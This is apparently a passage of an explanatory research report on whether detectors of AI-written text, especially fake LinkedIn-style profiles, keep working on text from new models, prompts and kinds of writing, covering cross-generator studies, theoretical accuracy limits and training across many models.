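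GPT-4 told genuine profiles from fake ones more accurately than the 30 people did. Gulati and colleagues gave it 180 genuine profiles and 180 fakes of both kinds. Without examples, it missed 43.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged two genuine profiles. With three labelled examples in the prompt, it missed 25% and flagged no genuine ones.

The retrained detectors missed far fewer fakes than GPT-4, but they had trained on thousands of labelled profiles that included both generators. A fairer comparison would test GPT-4 and a supervised detector on profiles from a generator the detector had not trained on. GPT-4's 25% miss rate is lower than the 42–52% of the detectors trained without AI-written profiles, but the mix of fakes was probably different. Some of the fakes also came from GPT-4, and the researchers did not test whether it classifies its own text differently from other models'.

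### The model and the prompt changed together

The cross-generator results are harder to interpret because the two sets of profiles differed in more than the generator. One research team gave GPT-3.5 only instructions, while another gave GPT-4 genuine profiles as examples. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's profiles may have missed some of GPT-4's because GPT-4 writes differently, or because the examples made its profiles more like those of real members.

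To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model, researchers would need four sets of profiles, with each model writing one set with examples and one without. If a detector trained on profiles that GPT-3.5 wrote without examples also missed many of the profiles that GPT-3.5 wrote with examples, the prompt would account for at least part of the loss. A platform could address a prompt effect by varying the prompts it uses to generate training profiles, but it would need access to other models if the model were the cause.

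The experiment also covers only OpenAI's models, which may resemble one another more than they resemble Claude or Gemini. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) found that transfer can be uneven even within the GPT family, at least for student essays. Larger gaps between companies seem likely. On the project's *conclusion and future work* page, Gulati and colleagues list Claude, Gemini and open models such as LLaMA and Mixtral as generators still to be added.

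They also acknowledge that their dataset has no AI-polished profiles from honest members. Retraining could make this problem worse, because the detector now learns from 1,260 AI-written profiles, all labelled fake. The low false reject rate doesn't show that the detector would accept such profiles from honest members, since few of the genuine members in the dataset can have used a chatbot.

### Later studies

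As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a detector on LinkedIn-style profiles from Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen or any OpenAI model newer than GPT-4 Turbo. Mohiuddin and Almogren's study of LinkedIn profiles reused the 3,600 Houston profiles and added none from other models. The direct evidence on profiles therefore covers only two models, which companies and fraudsters have had years to replace.

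The closest later work uses résumés, which contain much of the same information. Yamashita, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Fake Careers*, used language models to generate career histories and found that conventional text detectors did poorly on them. Their system, CareerScape, links the employers and jobs in genuine résumés into a large network and compares each career history with it. It outperformed the best existing methods by 5.8% to 85% in relative terms. This suggests that wording is not a reliable sign of AI writing when a text consists mostly of job titles and dates, whichever model wrote it.

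Loizidou, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Corpus and Baselines for Distinguishing Authentic, AI-Generated, and AI-Enhanced Resumes*, collected the AI-polished examples that the LinkedIn datasets lack. Their 420 résumés for IT jobs are split equally among authentic, AI-enhanced and fully AI-generated ones. An XGBoost classifier trained on résumés from this collection sorted them into the three groups with 95.3% accuracy. Two commercial detectors built for general text did much worse. Originality classified 55.7% of the résumés correctly and recognised only 71 of the 140 authentic ones. Writer classified 25% correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, and did worst on the AI-enhanced résumés.

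## How do detectors fare on newer models and other kinds of text?

Cross-generator tests are far more common on essays, news, forum answers and social media posts than on profiles. Many early ones used M4 (2023) or its extension M4GT-Bench (2024), collections of human and machine text that cover several models, subjects and languages. Park and Kim note in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) that detection on M4 and a similar benchmark, RAID, became much worse when the generator or the subject was new. Companies have since replaced most of the models in those collections. Recent studies use newer models, and some change one thing at a time, as Xia, Stańczak and Roth did with the model, the prompt and the kind of text in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026).

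### The same kind of text from another model

In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Jiangang Hao of ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, varied only the model that generated the essays. Seven OpenAI models each wrote 200 essays of about 500 words on each of two GRE questions. Hao added 200 human essays and trained one detector per model. The detectors used only perplexity, measured with GPT-2, a 2019 model, for each essay as a whole and across its sentences.

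Every detector did well on essays from the model it was trained on. The detectors for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini also worked on one another's essays, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9, but they generally did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. The detectors for o4-mini and GPT-5 worked on each other's essays but did poorly on those of the other five models. OpenAI released o3-mini and o4-mini less than three months apart, so a platform could not have guessed from a model's name or release date which other models its detector would work on.

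Hao also trained a detector on essays from all seven models. It worked very well on each of them, and Hao recommends this approach. But the detector was not tested on text from models outside its training data, and neither were the profile detectors that Gulati and colleagues retrained on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Some detectors do very well on models they were not trained on. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa on about 18,500 human and 18,500 ChatGPT answers to questions from the HC3 collection. They adjusted the whole network, not just a classifier on top of its embeddings. They then tested it on answers that five openly downloadable models gave to the same kinds of questions. The AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993, compared with 0.999 on ChatGPT's answers.

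This is strong evidence that transfer is possible, but the five models are small and old. They have between 1.1 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Meta released the largest, Llama 2, in 2023, and the newest date from 2024. An impostor can now run much better models privately.

The same researchers also built simpler detectors, closer to the Houston method, that turn each text into a single embedding and pass it to a small classifier. Their performance dropped much more when the model changed. A logistic regression trained on Llama 2's answers had an AUROC of only 0.76 on Llama 3.1's, although both models come from Meta. The best type of classifier reached 0.82 on the same pair, compared with 0.99 on Llama 2. The profile detectors resemble these simpler ones more than the fine-tuned RoBERTa, and they were trained on fewer than 2,000 fakes.

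### Models from 2025 and 2026

Results on recent commercial models vary widely. Park and Kim's detector measures how similar a text's sentences are to one another. The models in its training data tended to produce bursts of very similar sentences, for instance when they restated a topic at a paragraph break. Park and Kim trained the detector on four public collections, including HC3 and M4, and tested it on three models that were not in the training data. Each test used 500 texts from one model and the same 500 human texts.

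The detector's accuracy was 92% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 89% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69% on GPT-5. It wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the human texts, but it missed 15% of the Gemini texts, 20% of the Claude texts and 62% of the GPT-5 texts. A platform that had tested it only on Gemini and Claude would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on GPT-5.

Even so, it did better than most of the alternatives. The researchers tested six other detectors, and five scored between 50% and 64% on all three models, not far above chance. One of those five had scored 93% on familiar generators. The sixth matched the new detector on GPT-5 and came close on the other two models, but it flagged 18% of the human texts as AI-written.

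In another test, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, compared two detectors that rely on 30 measurable features of writing, such as variation in sentence length. They trained one on the PAN benchmark of essays, news and fiction, where the main generator was GPT-4o. They trained the other on the COLING benchmark, which covers more subjects and models from several companies. The test texts came from three models that are newer than both benchmarks. These are the shares that each detector missed:

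| Generator | PAN detector | COLING detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The two detectors fail on different models, which the researchers take as evidence that each had learned the quirks of its own benchmark. The COLING detector is worse than the table suggests. Among 10,000 texts from its own benchmark, it flagged 74% of the human ones (2,753 of 3,720) as AI. A detector that flags that much human writing will catch most AI text, whichever model wrote it. The test on new models included no human texts, so it could not reveal this problem. The PAN detector flagged about 6% of human texts on its own benchmark, so its very low miss rates on DeepSeek and Gemini are more impressive.

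The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which *SnapJudge* (2026) included in its study of mathematical writing. Each model wrote 100 proofs and 100 passages of prose based on scientific papers from 2021. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, labelled at most a quarter of the passages as AI-written or mixed.

The researchers' own detectors, which had not been trained on text from either model, also did worse on these models than on earlier ones. The version that reads plain text caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs and 39% of Claude's. Both figures use a very strict threshold, at which the detector flagged 0.005% of the human passages used to set it. Mathematical proofs are hard to classify because convention dictates much of their wording, but that is also true of many job descriptions.

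### When the kind of text changes too

Baidya and colleagues concluded that a change in the kind of text hurts detectors more than a change of model. Their main evidence comes from a DeBERTa detector, which they had fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT answers as RoBERTa. They tested it on the five open models' answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61 for every model, which is little better than guessing.

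This evidence is weaker than it looks. About 69% of the questions in HC3 come from the same forum, so the subjects had hardly changed. The detector also reached 0.88 on another set of answers to the forum's questions, written by Mistral-7B. ELECTRA, a fine-tuned detector of a different type, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 on the five open models. One detector's sharp drop on one test may have been due more to how the researchers prepared the texts than to a change of domain.

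For a platform, a more important result from the same study is that the fine-tuned RoBERTa had an accuracy of only 80% on the Mistral answers, despite an AUROC of 0.97. It gave almost every AI answer a score near 1, so nearly all its errors must have been human answers that it flagged. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, 80% accuracy implies a false reject rate of about 40%. The detector still generally ranked AI answers above human ones, but many human answers now scored above the threshold. An operator could fix this by raising the threshold, but would need labelled examples of the new kind of text.

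In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) compared supervised and zero-shot detectors under a larger change in test data. They trained the supervised detectors on RAID, which has more than six million texts from 11 models in eight domains, and tested every detector on RAID, M4 and CHEAT, a collection of academic abstracts. Each cell below gives the share of AI texts the detector missed, then the share of human texts it flagged.

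| Detector | RAID | CHEAT abstracts | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (supervised) | 1%, 12% | 1%, 46% | 41%, 26% |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 20%, 11% | 0.5%, 5% | 56%, 2% |
| The researchers' own (supervised) | 6%, 1% | 2%, 2% | 96%, 2% |

BERT did well on RAID but flagged almost half of the human abstracts in CHEAT. Binoculars, which needs no training texts, was excellent on the CHEAT abstracts but missed more than half of the AI texts in M4. The table omits Fast-DetectGPT, a faster variant of DetectGPT, because it caught only 2% of the AI texts in RAID, 9% in CHEAT and none in M4. The researchers attribute such failures to the choice of reference model.

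The researchers' own detector had the best accuracy on RAID and on the CHEAT abstracts, but it caught only 4% of the AI texts in M4. They attribute its success on CHEAT to the abstracts in RAID, and its failure on M4 to longer texts and more informal writing. RAID's size and variety did not make the detector reliable on a kind of text that RAID did not cover. These tests changed the generators and the kind of text together, so the figures can't show how much of the loss each one caused.

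### Short posts

Social media posts are closer to the short fields of a profile than essays are. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, collected 11,000 human posts from X, all written before March 2022, on topics such as Brexit and climate change. They compared these with posts from two OpenAI and two Meta models. One of their experiments is the full cross-generator test, across two companies, that nobody has run on profiles. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa detector on each model's posts and tested it on the posts of all four, with equal numbers of human and AI posts. This table shows the accuracy:

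| Trained on | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 80% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 94% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

Detectors can transfer well from one company's models to another's. Those trained on Meta's models did almost as well on OpenAI's, but those trained on OpenAI's models lost more on Meta's. The loss was especially large for the detector trained on GPT-4o mini, which recognised GPT-4o almost perfectly but scored 71% on the smallest Llama. Transfer was also uneven for profiles, where training on GPT-3.5 helped with GPT-4 more than the reverse.

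Detectors trained on posts from the four ordinary models, however, were only 50–56% accurate on posts from fine-tuned versions of the same models, which have had extra training on a particular style of writing. Training on posts from the exact fine-tuned version raised accuracy to 72–86%, but a defender is unlikely to have those posts because whoever fine-tunes a model can keep it private. Detectors trained on posts from another version, fine-tuned from the same model on a different amount of similar text, were 67–78% accurate.

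GPTZero, a commercial detector, did no better. Its accuracy was between 82% and 97% on one set of posts from the ordinary models, but about 50% on posts from the fine-tuned ones, the same as guessing. In a study with 250 participants, human readers were 61% accurate on posts from ordinary GPT-4o and 54% accurate on posts from a fine-tuned version.

The LinkedIn studies included no fine-tuned generators, so their miss rates do not apply to an impostor who uses one. The results on posts suggest that detectors would miss such an impostor's profiles at a much higher rate.

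### Asking a language model to judge

Another approach is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a person or a machine wrote a text, much as Gulati and colleagues did with GPT-4. Newer models do this much better, at least on other kinds of text.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models judge one another's writing. The test included 1,000 human texts from M4GT-Bench and 1,000 texts from each model, most of them with a target length of 150 to 300 words. The researchers sorted the models into three generations by release date and averaged the error rates:

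| Judges | Missed, 2023–early 2024 generators | Missed, 2024–25 generators | Missed, 2026 generators | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84% | 83% | 82% | 13% |
| 2024–25 | 40% | 40% | 48% | 37% |
| 2026 | 7% | 6% | 13% | 4% |

The 2026 models miss about twice as many texts from their own generation as from earlier ones, so newer writing is still harder to detect. But the choice of judge affects accuracy much more than the choice of generator. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99.2% accuracy across all 15 generators. Texts written by Claude Opus 4.7 were the hardest to detect.

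The researchers also checked whether a model judges its own text differently from other models' text, which the GPT-4 test on profiles did not settle. They found no consistent pattern. Four of the 15 models were significantly better at recognising their own writing than that of other models from the same generation. Three were significantly worse, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy was about five points lower on its own text.

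These results may be somewhat inflated, because M4GT-Bench has been public since 2024 and the 2026 models may have seen some of its human texts in training and recognised them. Still, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports a similar improvement on other benchmarks. The models had to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each document's prose, and whether a human or an AI came up with its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o got both answers right 27% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 got both right 59% of the time, and current frontier models 91%. The best closed models now match detectors built specifically for the task.

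Separating prose from ideas could be useful for profiles, because an AI-polished profile has human ideas in AI prose, while a persona that a model invents has AI ideas too. The distinction would not catch an impostor who makes up a career and asks a chatbot only to write it up. It also depends on a broad definition of AI prose. The benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model, and in the lightest case the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold, so two good detectors could disagree about the same honest member's profile.

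### From essays and posts to profiles

The table summarises the tests in which trained detectors faced a generator that was new to them.

| Kind of text | Study | Test generators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-word essays | *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* | Other GPT models | AUROC above 0.8 among five models, poor between those five and the other two |
| Answers to questions | Baidya and colleagues | Five small open models | AUROC 0.976–0.993 (RoBERTa) |
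| Mixed benchmarks | Park and Kim | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 | 15%, 20% and 62% missed |
| Mixed benchmarks | Pudasaini and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | 0.4–23% missed |
| Social media posts | Dawkins and colleagues | Ordinary models | 71–99.6% accuracy |
| Social media posts | Dawkins and colleagues | Fine-tuned models | 50–56% accuracy after training on ordinary models |

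GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 was the hardest model to catch for both Park and Kim's detector and the PAN detector, and the essay detectors trained on five earlier GPT models also struggled with GPT-5. They had this trouble even though they used different evidence (sentence similarity, 30 style features, and perplexity, respectively). So a detector trained on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 profiles may well have the same trouble with GPT-5 profiles, though nobody appears to have checked. It would still be a mistake to average the figures above and apply the result to LinkedIn.

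These figures may not carry over to profiles, partly because profile fields are often short. Park and Kim found that their detector's false reject rate, normally below 1%, rose to 64–71% on texts under 500 characters in two of their three tests. Many job descriptions are shorter than that, and a list of skills has no sentences to compare. Joining all the fields would make a longer text, but it still would not read like an essay.

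Profiles are also formulaic in their own way, even when honest people write them, so a detector built for another kind of text could flag many honest members. Park and Kim's detector flagged 25% of human-written news articles, which they attribute to the regular structure of news writing. Tests that use only AI-written profiles would not reveal these false positives, which are a separate risk from missing text written by a new generator.

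Essays and posts also have nothing like a profile's counts of jobs, skills and connections, so experiments on them could not have predicted how much those counts affected transfer in Gulati and colleagues' tests.

The age of many of the human texts is also a problem. Dawkins and colleagues' posts date from before March 2022, and the genuine LinkedIn profiles are only slightly newer. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* reports that false alarms rise on newer human text, although some of that text may be AI-written, since nobody can verify who wrote it. A false reject rate measured on 2022 profiles could therefore underestimate the rate for people who sign up today.

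## Why does detection carry over to some models and not others?

A detector trained on one model's text learns a rule that separates that text from the human texts in the training data. Usually many rules would do this equally well, and the training data provides no basis for choosing one that also works on other models. So whether the detector works on a new model depends partly on which rule it happens to learn and partly on how closely the new model's text resembles the original model's.

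### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector measures each profile with a pair of numbers. The first is the number of stock phrases per 100 words, and the second is how much the sentences vary in length, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Written by | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | (1, 7) | (2, 6) | (3, 8) |
| Model A | (7, 2) | (8, 3) | (9, 1) |
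| Model B | (6, 7) | (7, 6) | (8, 9) |

The training data contains only the human profiles and model A's. At least three simple rules separate those two groups perfectly:

| Flag a profile if | People flagged | Model A caught | Model B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has more than 5 stock phrases | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| its sentence variety is below 5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| its stock phrases exceed its sentence variety | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

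All three rules would keep scoring well on more of model A's profiles, so testing on them would not show which rule is best. A decision tree could use either stock phrases or sentence variety, and the software would break the tie by something irrelevant, such as column order. Logistic regression would weigh both and come close to the rule that compares them.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. Sentence variety alone would be useless to a detector trained on model B's profiles, because B's values overlap with people's. The detector would have to rely mostly on stock phrases, which also distinguish model A's profiles from people's. This may be why Dawkins and colleagues found that detectors trained on Meta's models did well on OpenAI's posts, while those trained on OpenAI's models did worse on Meta's.

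Ren, Raghavan and Garg prove in *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) that a detector can perfectly classify its training data, made up of texts by people and model A, yet label some of model B's texts as human. Their proof takes a rule that classifies everything correctly, including model B's texts, and reverses its answer only for texts that B writes but that people and model A never do. The altered rule still has a perfect score on the training data, but it labels those texts as human. The proof requires only that B sometimes writes something A never would, and that the classifier is flexible enough to represent the altered rule.

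Ayoobi and colleagues trained their profile detectors on 840 profiles in their first experiment, and BERT's standard embeddings contain 768 numbers. A linear rule with 768 weights could fit almost any labelling of 840 profiles, even a random one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same problem in systems for medical imaging, language processing and other tasks (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They trained copies of a system on the same data and changed only arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The copies scored about equally on ordinary tests but could behave very differently on tests designed to resemble real use.

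They distinguish this from a misleading clue that is the best predictor in the training data. One skin cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining doesn't help in such a case, because every copy learns to rely on the same clue. The counts of jobs and skills that identified Gulati and colleagues' GPT-4 profiles as fake seem more like the ink marks, since almost any classifier would have used them.

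Text detectors also show signs of the arbitrary kind of failure. Pudasaini and colleagues trained two types of classifier on the PAN benchmark, which had F1 scores there of 97.3% and 96.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the COLING benchmark, the same two scored 76.6% and 67.2%, a gap that their PAN scores would not have predicted. Both COLING scores are poor, since flagging every text would score about 77%.

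### What detectors rely on

To find out what their detectors had learned, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a detector's score among the features that produced it. The PAN detector relied most on the variety of parts of speech, while the COLING detector relied on the number of paragraphs and on how much a text shrinks when compressed.

Paragraph count reflects formatting more than authorship. Half of the AI texts that the COLING detector caught had a single paragraph. The AI texts it caught averaged about five paragraphs, compared with 13 for those it missed. The human texts it wrongly flagged had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for those it passed. A new model that uses more line breaks could therefore escape detection without writing any more like a person.

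Even a feature that works on both benchmarks may need a different threshold on each. In PAN, sentence length varied much more in human texts than in AI texts, with average standard deviations of 14.7 and 8.6 words. In COLING, the averages were 8.9 for human texts and 7.9 for AI texts. A threshold halfway between the PAN averages would classify the average human text in COLING as AI-written.

### The limit on every detector

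Some errors would remain whichever rule the detector learned. If people and a model sometimes write exactly the same text, nothing in the text shows which of them wrote it.

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two sources of text differ. It is the largest possible difference between their probabilities of producing a text from the same set. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible texts.

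Suppose that a job description on a profile can take only four forms:

| Job description | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| A few words | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| A stock sentence | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| A detailed paragraph | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 100 points, so TV is 0.5. The best rule flags the forms that the model uses more often than people do, the stock sentence and the detailed paragraph. It catches 80% of the model's descriptions and passes 70% of people's, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 75%.

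No detector can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, which is 75% in this example. Ren and colleagues give a short proof. If a detector passes a share H of human texts and a share M of AI texts as human, its balanced accuracy is (H + 1 − M)/2, or 1/2 + (H − M)/2. By definition, H − M cannot be larger than TV.

A better algorithm can approach this limit but not pass it. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that detection could be perfect only if no person could write any text that a model might write.

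*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that a detector's AUROC cannot exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. When TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.875. The paper argues that people who want to avoid detection can use a language model to imitate human writing, which lowers TV and therefore the limit for every detector.

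*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues in response that the limit on accuracy rises quickly with more text, as long as the sources still differ somewhat. In the example, the best possible balanced accuracy is 75% with one job description, about 80% with two and about 85% with three. These figures assume that the descriptions are independent. Descriptions in a real profile tend to be alike, so each extra one would probably raise the limit by less.

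*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the argument to AI text that is partly human-like. By its formula, a detector needs four times as much text for the same guarantee if half of the text is human-like.

### Did the detector fail, or was the task impossible?

Nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) for real profiles, because that would require the probability of every possible profile. But a detector's balanced accuracy puts a lower bound on it, because TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

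After Gulati and colleagues retrained their detectors on profiles from both models, the detectors missed at most 2.6% of the fakes and rejected at most 2.4% of the genuine profiles. Their balanced accuracy was therefore at least 97.5%, which means the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake profiles was about 0.95 or more. So the detectors that missed many GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 profiles before retraining had learned the wrong rule for the task, since a much better one existed.

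This applies only to the profiles in that dataset, and part of the difference between the groups may come from how the researchers made the fakes. Schnell stresses that neither human nor AI writing has a single fixed distribution. A new prompt changes what a model writes, so profiles from an impostor who uses different prompts have a different TV, possibly a much lower one.

None of the transfer tests has shown that detection is impossible, because someone may still build a better detector. Dawkins and colleagues' detectors were only 72–86% accurate on posts from fine-tuned models, even after training on posts from the exact version. That accuracy implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.44 to 0.72 between human and AI posts, and the true figure could be close to 1.

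### Changing one thing at a time

Xia and colleagues ran the most systematic test of why transfer fails. They started with 12,000 human texts, 3,000 each of scientific abstracts, news articles, Amazon reviews and answers to questions. Seven models (Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, Solar, a DeepSeek model and three sizes of Qwen 2.5) then wrote their own version of each text in six prompting styles, which produced 504,000 AI texts.

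The prompting styles were:

- a plain instruction
- three human-written examples
- one human-written example whose style the model had to imitate
- an instruction to think step by step
- a worked example with a person's step-by-step instructions
- repeated rounds in which the model criticised its own draft and tried to make it sound more human

The researchers specified the length of each text and deleted obvious signs of AI, such as "Certainly!", headings and bullet points. They fine-tuned two detectors, one based on RoBERTa and the other on DeBERTa, for every combination of model, prompt and kind of text. In each test, they changed only one of the three.

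The detectors were mostly more than 95% accurate on the same kind of text they had trained on. When the model changed, accuracy fell most for detectors trained on Qwen or Solar and tested on Llama's text. Transfer between the other models was more stable. Among the prompting styles, three-example prompts were the hardest to transfer to or from, with accuracy of 80–89%. The other styles made little difference.

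Accuracy dropped most when the kind of text changed. It fell as low as 57% when detectors trained on abstracts were tested on news. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

Overlap between human and AI writing can't explain the worst of these results. When Llama wrote news articles from a plain instruction, detectors trained on those articles were at least 99% accurate on them, so the articles were easy to tell from human ones. The exception is news that Llama wrote from three examples, where even detectors trained on the same kind of text were only 78–79% accurate. The examples may have made Llama's articles much more like human ones, or 1,500 training articles of each kind may have been too few.

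### No single feature explains the failures

The researchers also checked whether 80 linguistic features could explain which transfers failed. For each feature, they measured the gap between human and AI texts in the training data and subtracted the corresponding gap in the test data. For example, the past tense had shifted if people used it much more than the model did in the training data but only slightly more in the test data. They then calculated how closely these shifts tracked accuracy.

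When the model changed, the DeBERTa detectors' accuracy correlated most strongly with the past tense, at 0.42, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The RoBERTa detectors' accuracy correlated most strongly with the pronoun "it", at 0.39. When the kind of text changed, the strongest correlation was with the passive voice, at about 0.3, and none of the correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of features tested. Overall, correlations were even weaker when the prompt changed.

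Some correlations were much stronger. For Llama's reviews, the number of short sentences correlated with accuracy across prompts at more than 0.7. But the strongest of 80 correlations in a small set of tests will often be high by chance. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causes.

The method may also understate how much the features matter, because it treats a growing gap and a shrinking gap as opposites, although either might hurt a detector. Still, the two types of detector depended on different features despite having the same training data, which fits the argument that many rules work equally well.

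### Model, prompt or kind of text?

| What changed | Worst result in Xia and colleagues' tests | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama | Missed AI texts |
| Prompting style | 80–89% accuracy with three-example prompts | Missed AI texts |
| Kind of text | 57% accuracy, from abstracts to news | Human texts flagged, AI texts missed, or both |

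The kind of text had the largest effect, probably because changing it also changes the human writing, and with it the false reject rate. When Ren and colleagues moved detectors to a new kind of text, the detectors still caught at least 98% of the AI texts but also flagged 76–90% of the human ones. Training on far more AI than human text made these false alarms more common.

Human writing is also more varied than AI writing, so a detector's training data covers less of it. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) measured the average distance between texts in two collections. In one, human texts were 0.47 apart and AI texts 0.30. In the other, which included AI texts altered to avoid detection, human texts were 0.87 from one another and 0.79 from the AI texts.

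Detectors can wrongly flag people whose writing is unlike the training data. In an experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 12%. Many of the detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. The detectors date from 2023, and a later one built for GRE essays showed no bias against non-native speakers.

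Knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict whether a detector trained on another model will work on it. Qwen and Solar come from different companies, yet their texts had similar linguistic features, and Hao's essay detectors split OpenAI's models into two groups. Ren and colleagues found that detectors transferred better between models whose sentences were harder to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.755. In their tests, a detector trained on a chat version of Llama caught 90% of texts from the chat version of MPT, another company's model, but only 41% of texts from MPT's base version. Chat training seems to have affected the models' style more than which company built them.

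### What this suggests for profiles

Nobody has run an experiment like Xia and colleagues' on profiles, so applying these results to profiles is inference. A platform that trains its detector on profiles avoids a change in the kind of text, the largest of the three changes. It would face that change if it bought a detector built for essays, or if its new members came from professions or countries that were rare in the training data.

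Whether detection carries over to profiles may depend more on the prompt than on the model. Gulati and colleagues gave GPT-4 genuine profiles as examples, which is close to the prompting style that transferred worst in Xia and colleagues' tests. If nearly all the errors in those tests were missed AI texts, an accuracy of 80–89% means the detectors missed 22–40% of the AI texts. The detectors trained on GPT-3.5 profiles missed roughly 27–32% of the GPT-4 profiles, so the examples alone could have caused that many misses.

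Profiles also contain few full sentences. A list of skills has no tense, and members often leave out "I" when they describe their jobs. Detectors therefore have less grammar to work with and may rely more on stock phrases, which fields are filled in, and how many entries each has. Like the number of paragraphs in COLING, these features can depend heavily on the prompt. For example, an impostor can change the number of entries by asking the same model for five jobs instead of three.

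Stock phrases and fixed fields also lower the best accuracy any detector can reach, because people and models often fill a field with the same words. The fields of a complete profile may be distinctive in combination even if each one is ordinary, but a new account may have only one or two fields. The COLING detector's errors were concentrated in short texts. The most common length was 14 words for the AI texts it missed and 34 words for the human texts it wrongly flagged, about the length of many job descriptions.

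If this reasoning is right, a detector trained on the Houston team's ChatGPT profiles might do better on profiles that Claude or Gemini wrote from the same prompt than on profiles that ChatGPT wrote from genuine examples.

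## Can wider training or updating after release close the gap?

A platform can train its detector on text from many models, retrain it whenever a new model comes out, or let it adjust to the texts people submit. Each method has helped on essays, news or scientific abstracts. The only evidence for profiles comes from Gulati and colleagues' detectors, which learned to detect both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 profiles but were not tested on profiles from a third model.

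### Training on many models

A detector trained on many models might recognise a new one by the traits it shares with them. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, using 13 models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They collected 5,000 human texts each from news, film reviews and Wikipedia, and had every model continue each text from its first 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They cut the results to about 120 tokens, closer in length to a job description than an essay, and trained a separate detector on each model's output.

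On average, the detectors were 94–96% accurate on the model they had trained on. Detectors for mid-sized models tended to work on a larger model from the same family. On news by LLaMA 13B, the LLaMA 7B detector was about as accurate as the 13B detector. The GPT-3 detector lost less than four percentage points on GPT-4's news and 1.5 on its reviews.

Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was usually a little worse. The researchers guess that a smaller model leaves similar but more varied traces. The profile detectors showed the same pattern, perhaps for other reasons.

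No single detector worked on all 13 models. Pu and colleagues therefore compared a majority vote of the 13 detectors with one detector trained on all the data. They also trained detectors with some models left out. The table shows accuracy, with equal numbers of human and AI texts in every test:

| Detector | News, all 13 models | News, GPT-4 | Reviews, all 13 models | Reviews, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
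| Vote of 13 detectors | 81.1% | 50.6% | 85.2% | 52.0% |
| One detector, all 13 models | 88.0% | 88.2% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| One detector, without four large models | 88.2% | 85.9% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| One detector, without GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 79.5% | 42.7% | 89.0% | 62.8% |

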